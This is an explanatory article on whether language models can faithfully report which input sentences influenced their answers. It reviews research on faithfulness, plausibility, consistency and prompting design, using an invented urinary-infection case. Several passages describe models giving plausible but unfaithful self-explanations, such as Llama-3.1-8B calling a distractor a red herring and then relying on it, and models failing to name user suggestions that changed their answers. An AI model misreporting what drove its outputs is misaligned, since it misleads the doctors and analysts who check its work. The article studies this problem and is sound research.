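# Self-reported relevance labels: whether language models can say which parts of their input they used

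## What a relevance label can mean

A self-reported relevance label is a mark that a language model, when asked, gives a piece of its input to indicate how much that piece matters. A language model is a program that writes text one fragment at a time, choosing each fragment using probabilities computed from all the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. People give them long documents, such as a patient's history or a pile of reports, and ask questions about them. The answer can be wrong, and it seldom shows which parts of the document produced it. The easiest remedy is to ask the model to mark each sentence as, for example, highly relevant, slightly relevant or irrelevant.

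Judging whether such labels are correct is harder than getting them, because "matters" has more than one meaning. An invented patient case of four sentences is enough to pull the meanings apart:

1. A 26-year-old woman has had burning on urination, and an urge to urinate often, for two days.
2. She has no fever, no pain in her side and no vomiting.
3. A dipstick test finds nitrites and white cells in her urine.
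4. During a bout of pneumonia six years ago, her blood count showed 31,000 white cells per microlitre.

The question is whether she more likely has a bladder infection or a kidney infection. The correct answer is bladder, because her symptoms and the dipstick point to a urinary infection, and one that had reached the kidney would usually cause fever, pain in the side or vomiting. The old blood count is almost three times the upper limit of the normal range, but it comes from an illness that ended years ago. Suppose a model answers "kidney". It switches to "bladder" if we delete only the old blood count, but still answers "kidney" if we delete any other single sentence instead.

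### Which sentences matter?

A user who asks this may want the sentences that support the correct answer: those reporting the symptoms, the absence of fever and side pain, and the dipstick result. Someone with medical knowledge can identify these sentences without reference to any model.

The user may instead want the sentences that an expert would mark. That list will look similar, but it depends on the expert and the instructions. One doctor could reasonably find a young woman's symptoms sufficient for a diagnosis and leave the dipstick result unmarked because it only confirms that diagnosis, while another doctor might mark it.

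A sentence can also count as relevant if removing it would change this particular model's answer. Only the old blood count is relevant in this sense.

| Sentence | Supports the correct answer | The doctor marks it | Removing it changes this model's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burning and frequent urination | yes | yes | no |
| No fever, side pain or vomiting | yes | yes | no |
| Dipstick result | yes | no | no |
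| Old blood count | no | no | yes |

The last column records influence, which is the change in a model's answer, or in the probability of that answer, when someone removes or alters a piece of its input. Researchers use several formulas to measure it. Influence is specific to one model and one input. Another model might ignore the old blood count, which would change the last column but not the first. Influence also differs from use in the everyday sense. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) defines influence by removal and counts information as non-influential when it only reinforces an answer that the model would have given anyway. The dipstick result may well have entered the computation behind "kidney" and still be labelled "no", because the symptoms point to a urinary infection without it.

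Real models do make this mistake. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added irrelevant information to school arithmetic problems, and accuracy fell sharply. In *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) added a joke containing a medical term, or a remark about somebody else's illness, to questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Accuracy fell by up to 17.9%, though the commercial models of early 2025 lost only about 4% on average. *MedPAIR* (Hao, Alhamoud and colleagues, 2025), which compares relevance judgements by physicians in training and by models, gives the example of an extreme laboratory value that has no bearing on the question.

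One dataset covers all three meanings of relevance. In *EXCISE*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) had a model write distracting sentences for medical exam questions and kept, for each question, the one that misled that model most. Two doctoral students in geriatric epidemiology then read 100 of the altered questions and judged separately whether the added sentence changed the correct answer and whether a clinician would use it as evidence. Neither student ever answered yes to either, although on the second, one answered "possibly" once and the other four times. Yet all nine openly available models in the test lost between 19 and 32 percentage points of accuracy. Ordinary stray remarks will presumably do less harm, since these sentences were chosen to mislead, but the results show that a sentence can change a model's answer even when human readers judge it irrelevant in both of the other senses.

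A sentence can influence a model's answer without causing an error. In questions without a distractor, Hong and colleagues found that the most influential sentence was often a key clinical finding, and when they blocked three models from using the most influential sentence, accuracy fell by 7.9 to 10.2 points. When a model relies on the sentences a good doctor would mark, the three lists largely match. Such cases can't show whether a label reflects what the model used or only resembles the doctor's opinion, so the informative cases are those where the lists differ.

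Written instructions can fail to separate these readings. Hao and colleagues gave the same definitions to physicians in training and to OpenAI's GPT-4o. "High relevance" covers sentences that directly answer the medical question and whose absence would make the answer worse. "Irrelevant" covers sentences whose removal would not affect anyone answering. The definitions don't specify whose answer would get worse. For a physician, the old blood count is plainly irrelevant. For the model that answered "kidney", the count doesn't help answer the medical question, but removing it changes the model's answer, so the sentence partly fits both categories.

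### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is the degree to which a label or explanation matches what influenced the model's answer. Plausibility is the degree to which the label or explanation looks right to people, and researchers usually measure it by agreement with human labels. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued for keeping the two strictly separate. Their definition of faithfulness is broader because it refers to the model's true reasoning process. Nobody can observe that process directly, so measured influence has to serve as a proxy.

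Either property can occur without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg point to systems in which one component makes a decision and another, trained on explanations written by people, generates the reasons. Those reasons will sound human, but they may not describe the decision.

They also imagine a program that highlights words in its input as the grounds for its output. It highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. People who work with this program will make better decisions, because highlighted punctuation warns them of an error. But every highlight misrepresents how the program decided, so the fact that highlights help users doesn't prove that they are faithful.

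Jacovi and Goldberg draw two rules from this. A test of an explanation's faithfulness should not rely on human judgements of the explanation's quality, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. The test should also not use "correct" labels supplied by humans, because those labels reflect beliefs about what the model ought to do. Under these rules, comparing a model's labels with a doctor's labels measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, however expert the doctor is.

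They also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is an approximation that loses information, so somebody will always find an input on which it fails. They recommend asking instead how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. Later results fit that advice. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) found that faithfulness varied with the type of explanation, the model and the task.

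Plausibility also has degrees, and it depends on the reader. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note that technical vocabulary may convince a layperson even when a doctor sees a flaw in the reasoning. They also warn against using a single reference explanation for tasks on which competent people differ. The two doctors who disagree about the dipstick are an example.

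### Consistency and calibration

Consistency is how much labels stay the same when someone repeats or rewords a request. Calibration is how closely a model's relevance ratings match how often the rated pieces of input prove influential. If a well-calibrated model rates a hundred sentences at 80%, about eighty of them should turn out to be influential.

A label can have any one of the four properties and lack the other three. Suppose the model that answered "kidney" marks the symptoms and the missing fever as highly relevant and dismisses the old blood count. The label is plausible because a doctor would find it reasonable, but it is unfaithful because the blood count determined the answer. If the model also gives high marks to sentences without influence in case after case, its labels are poorly calibrated. If it marks only the dipstick when asked again about the same case, they are inconsistent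 too.

Suppose instead that the model marks only the dipstick sentence, every time and however the user words the request. Its labels are perfectly consistent, but they miss both the symptoms a doctor would look for and the sentence that swayed the model, and they give a strong mark to a sentence that had no influence.

Labels that are only faithful look stranger. The model rates the old blood count as slightly relevant and everything else as irrelevant. It has correctly identified the sentence that reverses the answer, but no doctor would accept the choice. The rating is also much too weak for that sentence's effect, so the labels are poorly calibrated if the pattern recurs. If asked again, the model may give the doctor's list instead.

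A model's relevance ratings can be perfectly calibrated and still be uninformative or inconsistent. Suppose that over many cases one sentence in four proves influential, and the model rates every sentence at 25%. Its ratings are perfectly calibrated, but a doctor would find them useless because they do not separate the old blood count from the symptoms. Now suppose that half the sentences are long and half short, and that 40% of the long ones and 10% of the short ones prove influential. If the model uses those figures on some runs and 25% for every sentence on the others, it remains calibrated, but its ratings of the same sentence change from run to run.

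Labels can differ between runs and still be faithful, however. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that the same model can answer the same question differently on different runs. If it answers "kidney" on one run and "bladder" on the next, and the two answers depended on different sentences, faithful labels should differ too. A cleaner test is to hold the answer fixed and repeat the request for labels.

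### How a model produces an answer and a label

The answer and the relevance labels are both generated text. The model reads the case and the question as a string of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the string and repeats the step until the answer is complete. When the user then asks which sentences mattered, the software adds that request to the string and the model continues in the same way. The string now includes the word "kidney", but no record of why it was chosen over "bladder". Developers train models to continue text as people would write it and to produce replies that people rate highly, and both kinds of training favour the labels a doctor would give. Nothing in ordinary generation compares the label with the effect of deleting a sentence. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that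 a self-explanation comes from the same process as the prediction, without access to information about that process. They add that asking for an explanation may itself influence the decision.

Labels could still be faithful. The same network processes the same sentences when it writes the label, and results from its earlier computation can remain available to it, so whatever made the old blood count influential may also affect its label. But nothing guarantees this, and only experiments can show whether it happens.

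Results from Hong and colleagues hint at how a model's answer could conflict with its relevance label. They compared a model's internal representation of each sentence with its representation of the rest of the case. Among questions that a distractor had turned from right to wrong, the distractor was the worst-fitting sentence 78 to 93% of the time. The mismatch can therefore be detected inside the model even when its answer follows the distractor. In one example, the added sentence says that an aunt's parrot has teardrop-shaped feathers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, called the parrot a red herring in its written reasoning, then used it as a clue and chose teardrop cells over the correct smudge cells. When the researchers blocked the sentence, the model chose correctly, so a label of "irrelevant" would have been plausible but unfaithful to how the model reached its original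 answer.

### What a reader needs to check

A doctor has to approve the answer "kidney", a diagnosis that may call for heavier treatment. If the labels mark only the symptoms she would have marked herself, she rereads them, finds them accurate, and has no prompt to look at the old blood count. A faithful label would point her to the sentence about the blood count, and she would have a reason to reject the answer because that sentence is an odd basis for it.

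Vishwanath and colleagues print a reply whose stated reason is odd in this useful way. The question described a drowsy man who smelled of alcohol, with an added remark that a friend of his aunt carried candy for low blood sugar. GPT-4o wrongly chose low blood sugar and cited the candy as part of its reason. This is a single reply with no removal test, so the stated reason may or may not reflect what the model used, but any reader can see that the candy is a poor reason for the answer.

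A label is dangerous when it is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. Madsen and colleagues call the result unsupported confidence. Product design may make this worse. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the demand for user-friendly explanations increases plausibility, possibly at the expense of faithfulness.

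For some tasks, plausible labels are enough. A doctor who wants a forty-sentence history shortened before she reads it herself needs the sentences another doctor would keep, whether or not they influence the model. These labels become a problem when someone treats them as an account of which sentences the model used to produce an answer.

Reports that cite sources raise the same difficulty. Suppose an analyst mentions in her request that a firm's sales grew by 8%, and the model's report also gives 8%. This is a second confirmation only if the model would have reached that figure from the other documents. If it gives 8% only because she did, she is counting one source twice. Zhou and colleagues make this argument about users' suggestions in general, and they distinguish it from the usual check on citations, which is whether the cited source supports the claim. A source can support a sentence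 that the model would have written without it. Checking support helps the analyst judge whether a claim is true, but she also needs to know which claims depended on a source so that she can revisit them if the source turns out to be wrong. Zhou and colleagues tested eleven frontier models. Nine usually failed to name a user's suggestion that had changed their answer. The other two named such suggestions more often but also credited many that had made no difference.

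## How models are asked to label their input

Anyone who asks a model for relevance labels has to divide the input into units, choose a scale, word the request, decide whether to show worked examples, and place the request before or after the answer. A program then reads the reply and may combine it with others. Most of these decisions can change the labels even when the answer and its causes stay the same.

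### Units and output forms

Sentences are convenient units because a program can number them and a reader can check them, but one sentence may hold several facts. In the case of the woman with a bladder or kidney infection, the second sentence rules out fever, side pain and vomiting, and a single label can't show which of the three mattered. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) addressed the same problem in scoring models' explanations by having a language model break each explanation into single-fact claims and merge restatements. A language model could split a patient's history the same way, but the reworded facts would no longer match the original text, which makes it harder to delete one and run the model again. Labelling single words avoids the rewording, but a word carries little meaning alone. For example, deleting "no" from "no fever" reverses the finding.

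Soni and Demner-Fushman (2026), in *A Dataset for Addressing Patient’s Information Needs*, had people sort sentences from hospital notes into "essential" (an answer must use it), "supplementary" (it adds support) and "not-relevant". Clinicians reviewed the first 3,450 labels and changed 797, most often from essential to supplementary (318 cases). People who share a definition still disagree about where "essential" begins, and a model given the same definition also has to choose a threshold.

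A numerical score seems to avoid the need for a relevance threshold. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues asked ChatGPT to score every word and punctuation mark in a film review from -1 to 1, with three decimal places. One printed reply uses only 0, 0.5 and 0.75, and another uses only multiples of 0.1, so neither uses the three decimal places requested. Because the scale runs from negative to positive sentiment, a high score may also mean that a word is flattering rather than that it changed the classification. Huang and colleagues noted that people can't produce such detailed scores either, and added a version that asks only for the k most important words.

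The table shows how four common forms might look for the woman's case, with invented replies.

| Output form | Possible reply | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A label for every sentence | 1 high, 2 high, 3 low, 4 irrelevant | The reply has more or fewer labels than the case has sentences |
| The top two words or phrases | "burning", "white cells" | "White cells" occurs in both the dipstick result and the old blood count |
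| A score for every sentence | 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 | Nothing fixes what 0.5 means |
| An extracted quotation | "no fever or side pain" | The case does not contain these exact words |

A top-k list also fixes the number of marks in advance. Only one sentence in the woman's case changes the model's answer, so a request for two sentences forces at least one false attribution. Without a limit, a model can do well by marking everything. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) examines a test that checks only whether an explanation mentions the word that changed the answer. A model could get a perfect score by repeating its entire input. Labelling every sentence has the same weakness if the model may rate everything "high".

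Some forms are easier to check because a tester can feed the model's reply back to it and see whether its answer changes. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) includes a redaction form, in which the model returns its input with the influential word blacked out, so "I hate waking up early" becomes "I [REDACTED] waking up early". In the counterfactual form, the model rewrites the text so that its own answer should change.

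### Two questions that prompts confuse

"What matters to this question?" asks about the text, and a doctor could answer it without knowing that a model was involved, while "What did you rely on?" asks the model to report on itself. In the woman's case, the old blood count belongs only in the answer to the second question, so a model that leaves it out may still have answered the first one well.

Researchers' prompts often blur the difference between asking which parts of a text support an answer and asking which parts the model used. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) includes a prompt that requests a "self-explanation" but tells the model to explain "why the answer follows from the context", which is a question about the text. In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, Elbakian and Carton (2025) asked models to list the parts of a document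 that support their answer. This is closer to a self-report because it concerns the answer the model gave, but a passage can support an answer without having influenced it. Huang and colleagues did request a self-report in one prompt, which asked how important each word was "to your classification" after the model had classified the review. Their other prompt asked for each word's importance before the model had classified the review, so the two prompts differ in what they ask as well as in the order of the tasks.

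A prompt can ask the model to judge each part of its input by the effect of removing it, as the MedPAIR definitions partly do. The model's labels may still be unfaithful, because it has to estimate the effect of a removal that nobody has carried out.

Some prompts meant to improve explanations have made them less faithful. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models for edits that would change their own decisions. When the prompt guided them with rationales (reasons for the decision), the edits were smaller and matched human-marked evidence better, but they were less faithful.

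Other findings are less sensitive to wording. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models tried to predict a model's behavior with and without its explanations. For the best models, explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions, and the general conclusion held when the prompt varied. But those explanations were free prose, and even a useful one may omit the one input sentence that decided a particular answer.

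### What worked examples can teach

In zero-shot prompting, the model gets only an instruction. In few-shot prompting, it also gets a few completed examples, each with a text, question, answer and labels. The examples show the format, such as one label per sentence in order, and the threshold for relevance, such as whether a sentence that merely confirms a diagnosis counts.

Examples can also teach a model one annotator's marking habits. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) had three people mark the words that supported or refuted claims about climate change. Their average agreement was only 0.36 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Examples from one of these annotators would have taught a model habits that the other two did not share. Brandl and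 Eberle used no examples, and their four models agreed with the combined human marks at 0.12 to 0.24. On English film reviews, which are much shorter, agreement was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. Examples might raise these figures, but the gain would be in plausibility.

Worked examples cannot by themselves show a model which parts of a new case it used, because they were written before the model read that case. A doctor's marks show what the doctor found important. Even marks derived from removal tests on the same model would show only what affected its answers in other cases. The model could learn from them that extreme laboratory values often change its answers, but this would only help it guess what it used in the new case.

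*Explaining LLM-based Question Answering via the self-interpretations of a model* (Garigliotti, 2024) is an early comparison of zero-shot and few-shot prompts. The model was GPT-3.5, so the results are mainly of historical interest. For each of 60 questions, a search program retrieved three, five or ten Wikipedia passages, and the model had to answer and cite the passages it used. It saw no, one or two worked examples. Garigliotti used a basic prompt with only these instructions, a second that added the question of why the model thought this was the answer, and a third with the question of what it would have answered if the passages had come in a different order.

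Garigliotti calls the results of adding examples to the prompt mixed. With the basic prompt and three passages in ranked order, the share of correct answers found fell from 0.57 without examples to 0.51 with two. When the prompt included the question about passage order and the three passages were shuffled, it rose from 0.51 to 0.62, and the share of relevant passages cited rose from 0.65 to 0.82. These are a few of 81 combinations tested on only 60 questions, so small differences are weak evidence. More importantly, Garigliotti scored the answers and citations but not the replies to the added questions, so the experiment can't show whether the model interpreted itself correctly.

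Later work gives little reason to expect that examples make reports more faithful. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025), researchers gave a model the answer and asked it to explain why it was correct. Adding eight good examples made its rationales more comprehensive but also long and rigid, with no gain in overall quality. Adding written criteria for each answer category worked better, raising ratings of comprehensiveness and faithfulness. But these ratings were based on the text of the rationales, and no input was removed to test whether the model had used it.

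Siegel and colleagues tested influence by inserting a random adjective or adverb into a problem, then checking whether the answer changed and whether the explanation mentioned the new word. Models that imitated human-written explanations mentioned fewer of the inserted words on two datasets where those explanations were short, and more on a third where they were long, whether or not the words were influential. Models trained to follow instructions fell in between when they saw human-written explanations. The examples seem mostly to have changed how much the models mentioned, without making them better at picking out the words that mattered.

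Siegel and colleagues always used ten examples and varied only whether these included explanations. None of the studies described here changes the number of examples and then removes the input the model marked. It therefore appears that no one has measured whether few-shot prompting makes relevance labels more or less faithful than zero-shot prompting.

### Before, with or after the answer

If the model labels the sentences before it answers, its labels cannot be a report on the answer. They may influence the answer, however, because they become part of the text from which the model computes it. Siegel and colleagues found that models tended to be more confident in their answers when they had written an explanation first.

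If the model answers first, its answer is already in the context when it writes the labels, and it may choose labels that justify that answer. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* reports that when researchers supplied an incorrect answer, the model wrote a rationale to fit it, and the rationale was redundant, confused and partly based on misreadings of the text.

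A third arrangement interleaves the two, as when a model adds a citation to each sentence of its answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) treats such citations as a special class of self-explanation. Soni and Demner-Fushman compared them with citations that a model added in a second step, after it had finished the answer. All three models matched the sentences clinicians had marked as essential better when they added citations afterward. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 43.7 to 47.7% for Llama 3.3, from 50.0 to 51.8% for Llama 4 and from 42.4 to 47.7% for Mixtral. Each model found more of the essential sentences, but a smaller share of the sentences it cited were essential. The order seems to have changed how readily the models cited a sentence, much as examples do.

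Elbakian and Carton tried both orders but compared the accuracy of the answers. GPT-4 was significantly more accurate on three of five datasets when it answered first, by 3.6 to 5.2 percentage points. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro showed no significant difference. Siegel and colleagues also tried both orders in their inserted-word test, but with free-text explanations. None of these experiments shows which order gives more faithful labels for sentences.

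An answer-first prompt can still affect the answer if it announces the labelling task in advance. Huang and colleagues put both requests in one message, so ChatGPT had read the request for scores before it classified the review. Garigliotti's results suggest that this can matter. When asked which FA Cup Final Manchester United had won, the model answered "1990" with the basic prompt and "1990 FA Cup Final" when the prompt also asked "why". Sending the labelling request in a separate message, after the model has answered, avoids this problem. Brandl and Eberle did this for film reviews and news articles, but they requested marks only when the answer was correct. Their results therefore leave out wrong answers such as "kidney", where a faithful label would be most useful.

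### Reading and combining replies

A program has to match the model's reply to the input, and many replies aren't in the required format. Huang and colleagues struggled to get word scores in a consistent format until they asked for a Python list. They worried that this unnatural format might make the scores less faithful. Soni and Demner-Fushman's models sometimes left out citations or ran sentences together, so a program described the error to the model and let it try again, up to five attempts in all.

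Free text is harder to read automatically. Siegel and colleagues point out that a keyword search will count "this finding is irrelevant" as a mention of the finding. They considered using a language model to catch such cases, but early trials suggested it might introduce other errors.

Quotations are easy to verify by checking whether they occur in the document. Elbakian and Carton counted a reply as a failure if it contained no valid quotation. Failure rates stayed below 5% on three datasets of shorter texts. On long articles about clinical trials, they reached 40.3% for GPT-4 Turbo, which replaced GPT-4 for the longer inputs, and 25.0% for Gemini.

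Discarding failed replies can distort the results. On the trial articles, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy was 88.8% when it quoted evidence before answering, but according to the published counts, that figure covers only the 179 of 300 items that passed the quotation check. With worked examples but no request for evidence, its accuracy was 80.9%. Elbakian and Carton credit the request for evidence with the improvement, but if difficult articles also produce more failed quotations, leaving out those articles would raise accuracy by itself. If all the failures counted as wrong answers, accuracy would be 53%.

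The simplest way to combine several replies to the same request is a vote. Brandl and Eberle did this with human marks on film reviews by averaging them and applying a threshold of one half. The same rule would keep a sentence that a model marks in three runs out of five. Voting removes chance variation, but it also hides how much the replies differed and doesn't remove errors that recur in every run. A vote should include only runs that gave the same answer.

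### Wrong quotations and wrong answers

Elbakian and Carton studied whether a bad quotation is a sign that the answer is wrong. They took 300 items from each of five datasets in which people had marked the evidence. Each prompt contained two worked examples for each possible answer, four or six in total. The models never had to quote evidence without examples, so we can't tell from this study how much of their agreement with the annotators came from the examples.

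The table gives the average F1 score of the quotations against the human evidence, where 1 is a perfect match. The models gave their quotations before answering.

| Dataset and task | GPT-4, right answers | GPT-4, wrong answers | Gemini, right answers | Gemini, wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiRC, reading comprehension | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| SciFact, scientific claims | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
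| WikiAttack, personal attacks in comments | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| Evidence Inference, clinical trials | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| HealthFC, health claims | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Elbakian and Carton conclude that evidence errors and wrong answers are strongly related, but for Gemini this holds on only two of the five datasets. Gemini's scores on the clinical trials also look doubtful because they are higher than both the precision and the recall reported beside them, which is impossible if all the averages cover the same items.

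Part of the link may come from the datasets. A harmless Wikipedia comment has no human-marked evidence of an attack, so if a model wrongly calls it an attack, anything it quotes as proof counts as an error. This is consistent with GPT-4's results on the comments it misjudged, where its recall stayed at 0.92 while its precision fell to 0.18. The same could happen with a SciFact claim that the document neither supports nor contradicts.

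To find out why answers were wrong, Elbakian and Carton ran the models again with the human evidence included in the prompt. On HealthFC, GPT-4 Turbo had missed much of the evidence in 40 of its 55 wrong answers but answered correctly once it received that evidence. On WikiAttack, GPT-4 had found the evidence in 46 of 77 wrong answers and still misjudged the comment when given the evidence again. On SciFact, it had found much of the evidence in 30 of 50 wrong answers but answered correctly when the prompt singled out the human evidence. Elbakian and Carton attribute these SciFact errors to distracting extra quotations. But for claims without human evidence, an empty evidence list in the prompt may have revealed the answer.

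The researchers also deleted the human-marked evidence to see whether the models needed it. Where GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo had failed to quote much of this evidence, it answered correctly both with the evidence and without it in more than half of cases on every dataset except WikiAttack, including 38 of 50 cases on the clinical trials. The documents evidently contained other sufficient passages, so a quotation that doesn't match the annotators' choice can still be good evidence.

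All these scores compare the models' quotations with human judgement, so they measure plausibility. Elbakian and Carton accept that prompted explanations may not show how a model reached its answer, and ask only whether a wrong explanation signals a wrong answer. To test whether the quoted passages influenced the answers, they would have had to delete those passages from the input.

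## Whether the labels stay the same

Whether two sets of labels should match depends on what changed between the two requests. Some changes should make no difference, but others can alter the answer the labels describe.

### Changes that should not matter

The simplest test is to send the same request twice. The replies can differ because the software picks each token partly at random, so these differences are noise rather than an effect of wording. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If the model gives token i a raw score yᵢ, the software picks it with probability exp(yᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(yⱼ/T) over all tokens j. As the temperature T approaches zero, the token with the highest score gets nearly all the probability.

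The tester should repeat the request for labels in a fresh conversation, because in the original one the model can copy its earlier labels, which inflates agreement. The fresh conversation must still contain the original answer, so that both sets of labels describe the same answer. For the woman with a urinary infection, the tester should paste in the case, the question and the answer "kidney" before asking for labels.

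Labels depend on phrasing if they change more when the instruction is reworded than when it is repeated exactly, so a test needs both rewordings and exact repeats. The tester can also ask which sentences are irrelevant. If the only labels are "relevant" and "irrelevant", the reply should list exactly the sentences that the model did not mark as relevant. If there is also a "slightly relevant" label, a sentence with that label could be missing from both lists without contradiction.

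Each sentence should also keep its label when the tester shuffles the case, as long as the order carries no information. The old blood count is dated, so moving it to the top should not change its label. However, the model's answer may change with the order, so the tester has to check that first. None of the studies below shuffles a case's sentences and asks for new labels.

### Measuring agreement

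Percentage agreement is the share of sentences that get the same label in both runs. It is high almost automatically when one label dominates, as "irrelevant" may in a long patient history. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with pₑ, the agreement we would expect if each run used its labels as often as it did but assigned them at random:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

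Jaccard overlap divides the number of sentences marked in both runs by the number marked in at least one, so it ignores sentences that neither run marked. Fleiss' kappa can measure agreement among more than two runs.

Suppose two runs label ten sentences as relevant or irrelevant. Run 1 marks only sentence 4 as relevant, and run 2 marks only sentence 9. They agree on the other eight sentences, or 80%. By chance, both would label a sentence irrelevant 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and relevant 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 0.82. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / 0.18 = −0.11, slightly worse than chance. The table compares this with two runs that also agree on 80% of sentences but each mark half of them as relevant.

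| | Few sentences marked | Half the sentences marked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run 1 marks | 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Run 2 marks | 9 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 |
| Percentage agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.11 | 0.60 |
| Jaccard overlap | 0 | 0.67 |

Kappa can also understate agreement. If run 1 marks sentence 4 and run 2 marks sentences 4 and 9, they agree on nine of ten sentences, but kappa is only 0.62. Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, warn that kappa can be artificially low when most items get the same rating. If both runs give every sentence the same label, the formula divides zero by zero. Reporting kappa and percentage agreement together is therefore safest, as *JudgeSense* (2026) does for language models that grade text.

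### Identical requests

Most studies that repeat the same prompt measure the consistency of answers or grades, not relevance labels. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on eight multiple-choice tasks, running each task ten times at temperature zero. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs on 99.6% of navigation puzzles but only 50% of college mathematics questions. Mixtral did so on 7% of the mathematics questions.

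These models are old, but the likely cause of the variation is not specific to them. When Atil and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on their own machines without the usual techniques for speeding up models, its output was the same every time. They suspect that these techniques, such as processing several requests together, make hosted models' output vary, though they could not check this. Longer replies also varied more, so asking a model to label forty sentences may give less repeatable results than asking for the top two.

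Models' judgments are often more consistent in newer studies. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) repeated each judging task five times at temperature zero with twelve models and three prompts. Agreement across the repeats never fell below 95.54%.

Stadler and colleagues had four models score 122 short patient summaries written by medical students on six criteria, such as factual accuracy. They ran every combination of model and prompt five times at temperature zero. The table shows Fleiss' kappa across the five runs.

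| Model | Instructions only | Plus "think step by step" | Plus scored examples | Plus examples and reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Mistral Large | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.52 |

Examples made three of the four models more consistent. They might do the same for relevance labels.

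Mistral 7B looks much better on the intraclass correlation, which treats the scores as numbers. With instructions only, it reached 0.88 for the average of five runs. The standard conversion gives only about 0.59 for a single run, which is what a user who asks once gets.

Extracting items from a fixed document is closer to labelling its sentences. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) ran one model twice on 50 court judgments to extract the legal issues and the citations relevant to each. The F1 score between the two runs was 78.3% for issues and, for the issues found in both runs, 73.2% for citations. Two human experts agreed with each other more than the two runs did, with scores of 88.1% for issues and 97.1% for citations.

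Agreement can be far lower when the input also changes. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) gave the same prompt ten times to a system that writes reports with web citations. The median Jaccard overlap between the web addresses cited in pairs of reports was just over 0.01. The median report cited 79 addresses, so a typical pair shared one or two. This shows little about labels for a fixed document, because each run could draw on different web pages.

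The closest measurement of self-reports is in *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026). Models either chose a financial adviser for a client described by 18 facts or rated the risk of a prompt, and then named the three factors that most influenced the output. Before the main experiment, the researchers compared 13 ways of asking and measured instability, meaning how much the ranked factors changed between repeated queries. When models named the factors in their own words, average instability was 0.929 for the adviser task and 0.858 for the risk task. When they had to choose from a fixed list of names, the averages fell to 0.235 and 0.240. Some of the original instability may have come from models using different names for the same factor. Numbering the sentences of a patient's history should help in the same way as a fixed list.

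### Reworded requests

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether models that grade text give the same grades when the grading prompt is reworded. They added four paraphrases to each of a set of existing prompts and ran five models at a temperature close to zero. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.89 between identical requests. Between wordings it averaged 0.40 in their results table, but 0.24 in their text. Agreement was higher when models judged whether an answer followed from supplied evidence (0.69) than when they judged the overall quality of open-ended replies (0.28). People who graded with the same set of wordings reached 0.80.

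Some of the fall may be justified, because the paraphrases were not perfectly equivalent. Annotators rated their equivalence at 76 out of 100 on average. In one printed pair, a reply has to be understandable under the first prompt but "clear and easy to comprehend" under the second, which is a higher standard.

When Subasic and colleagues raised the temperature to 0.7, kappa between identical requests fell to 0.39. A researcher who found a kappa of 0.4 between paraphrases at that temperature, without repeating identical requests for comparison, could easily blame the wording for what was only sampling noise.

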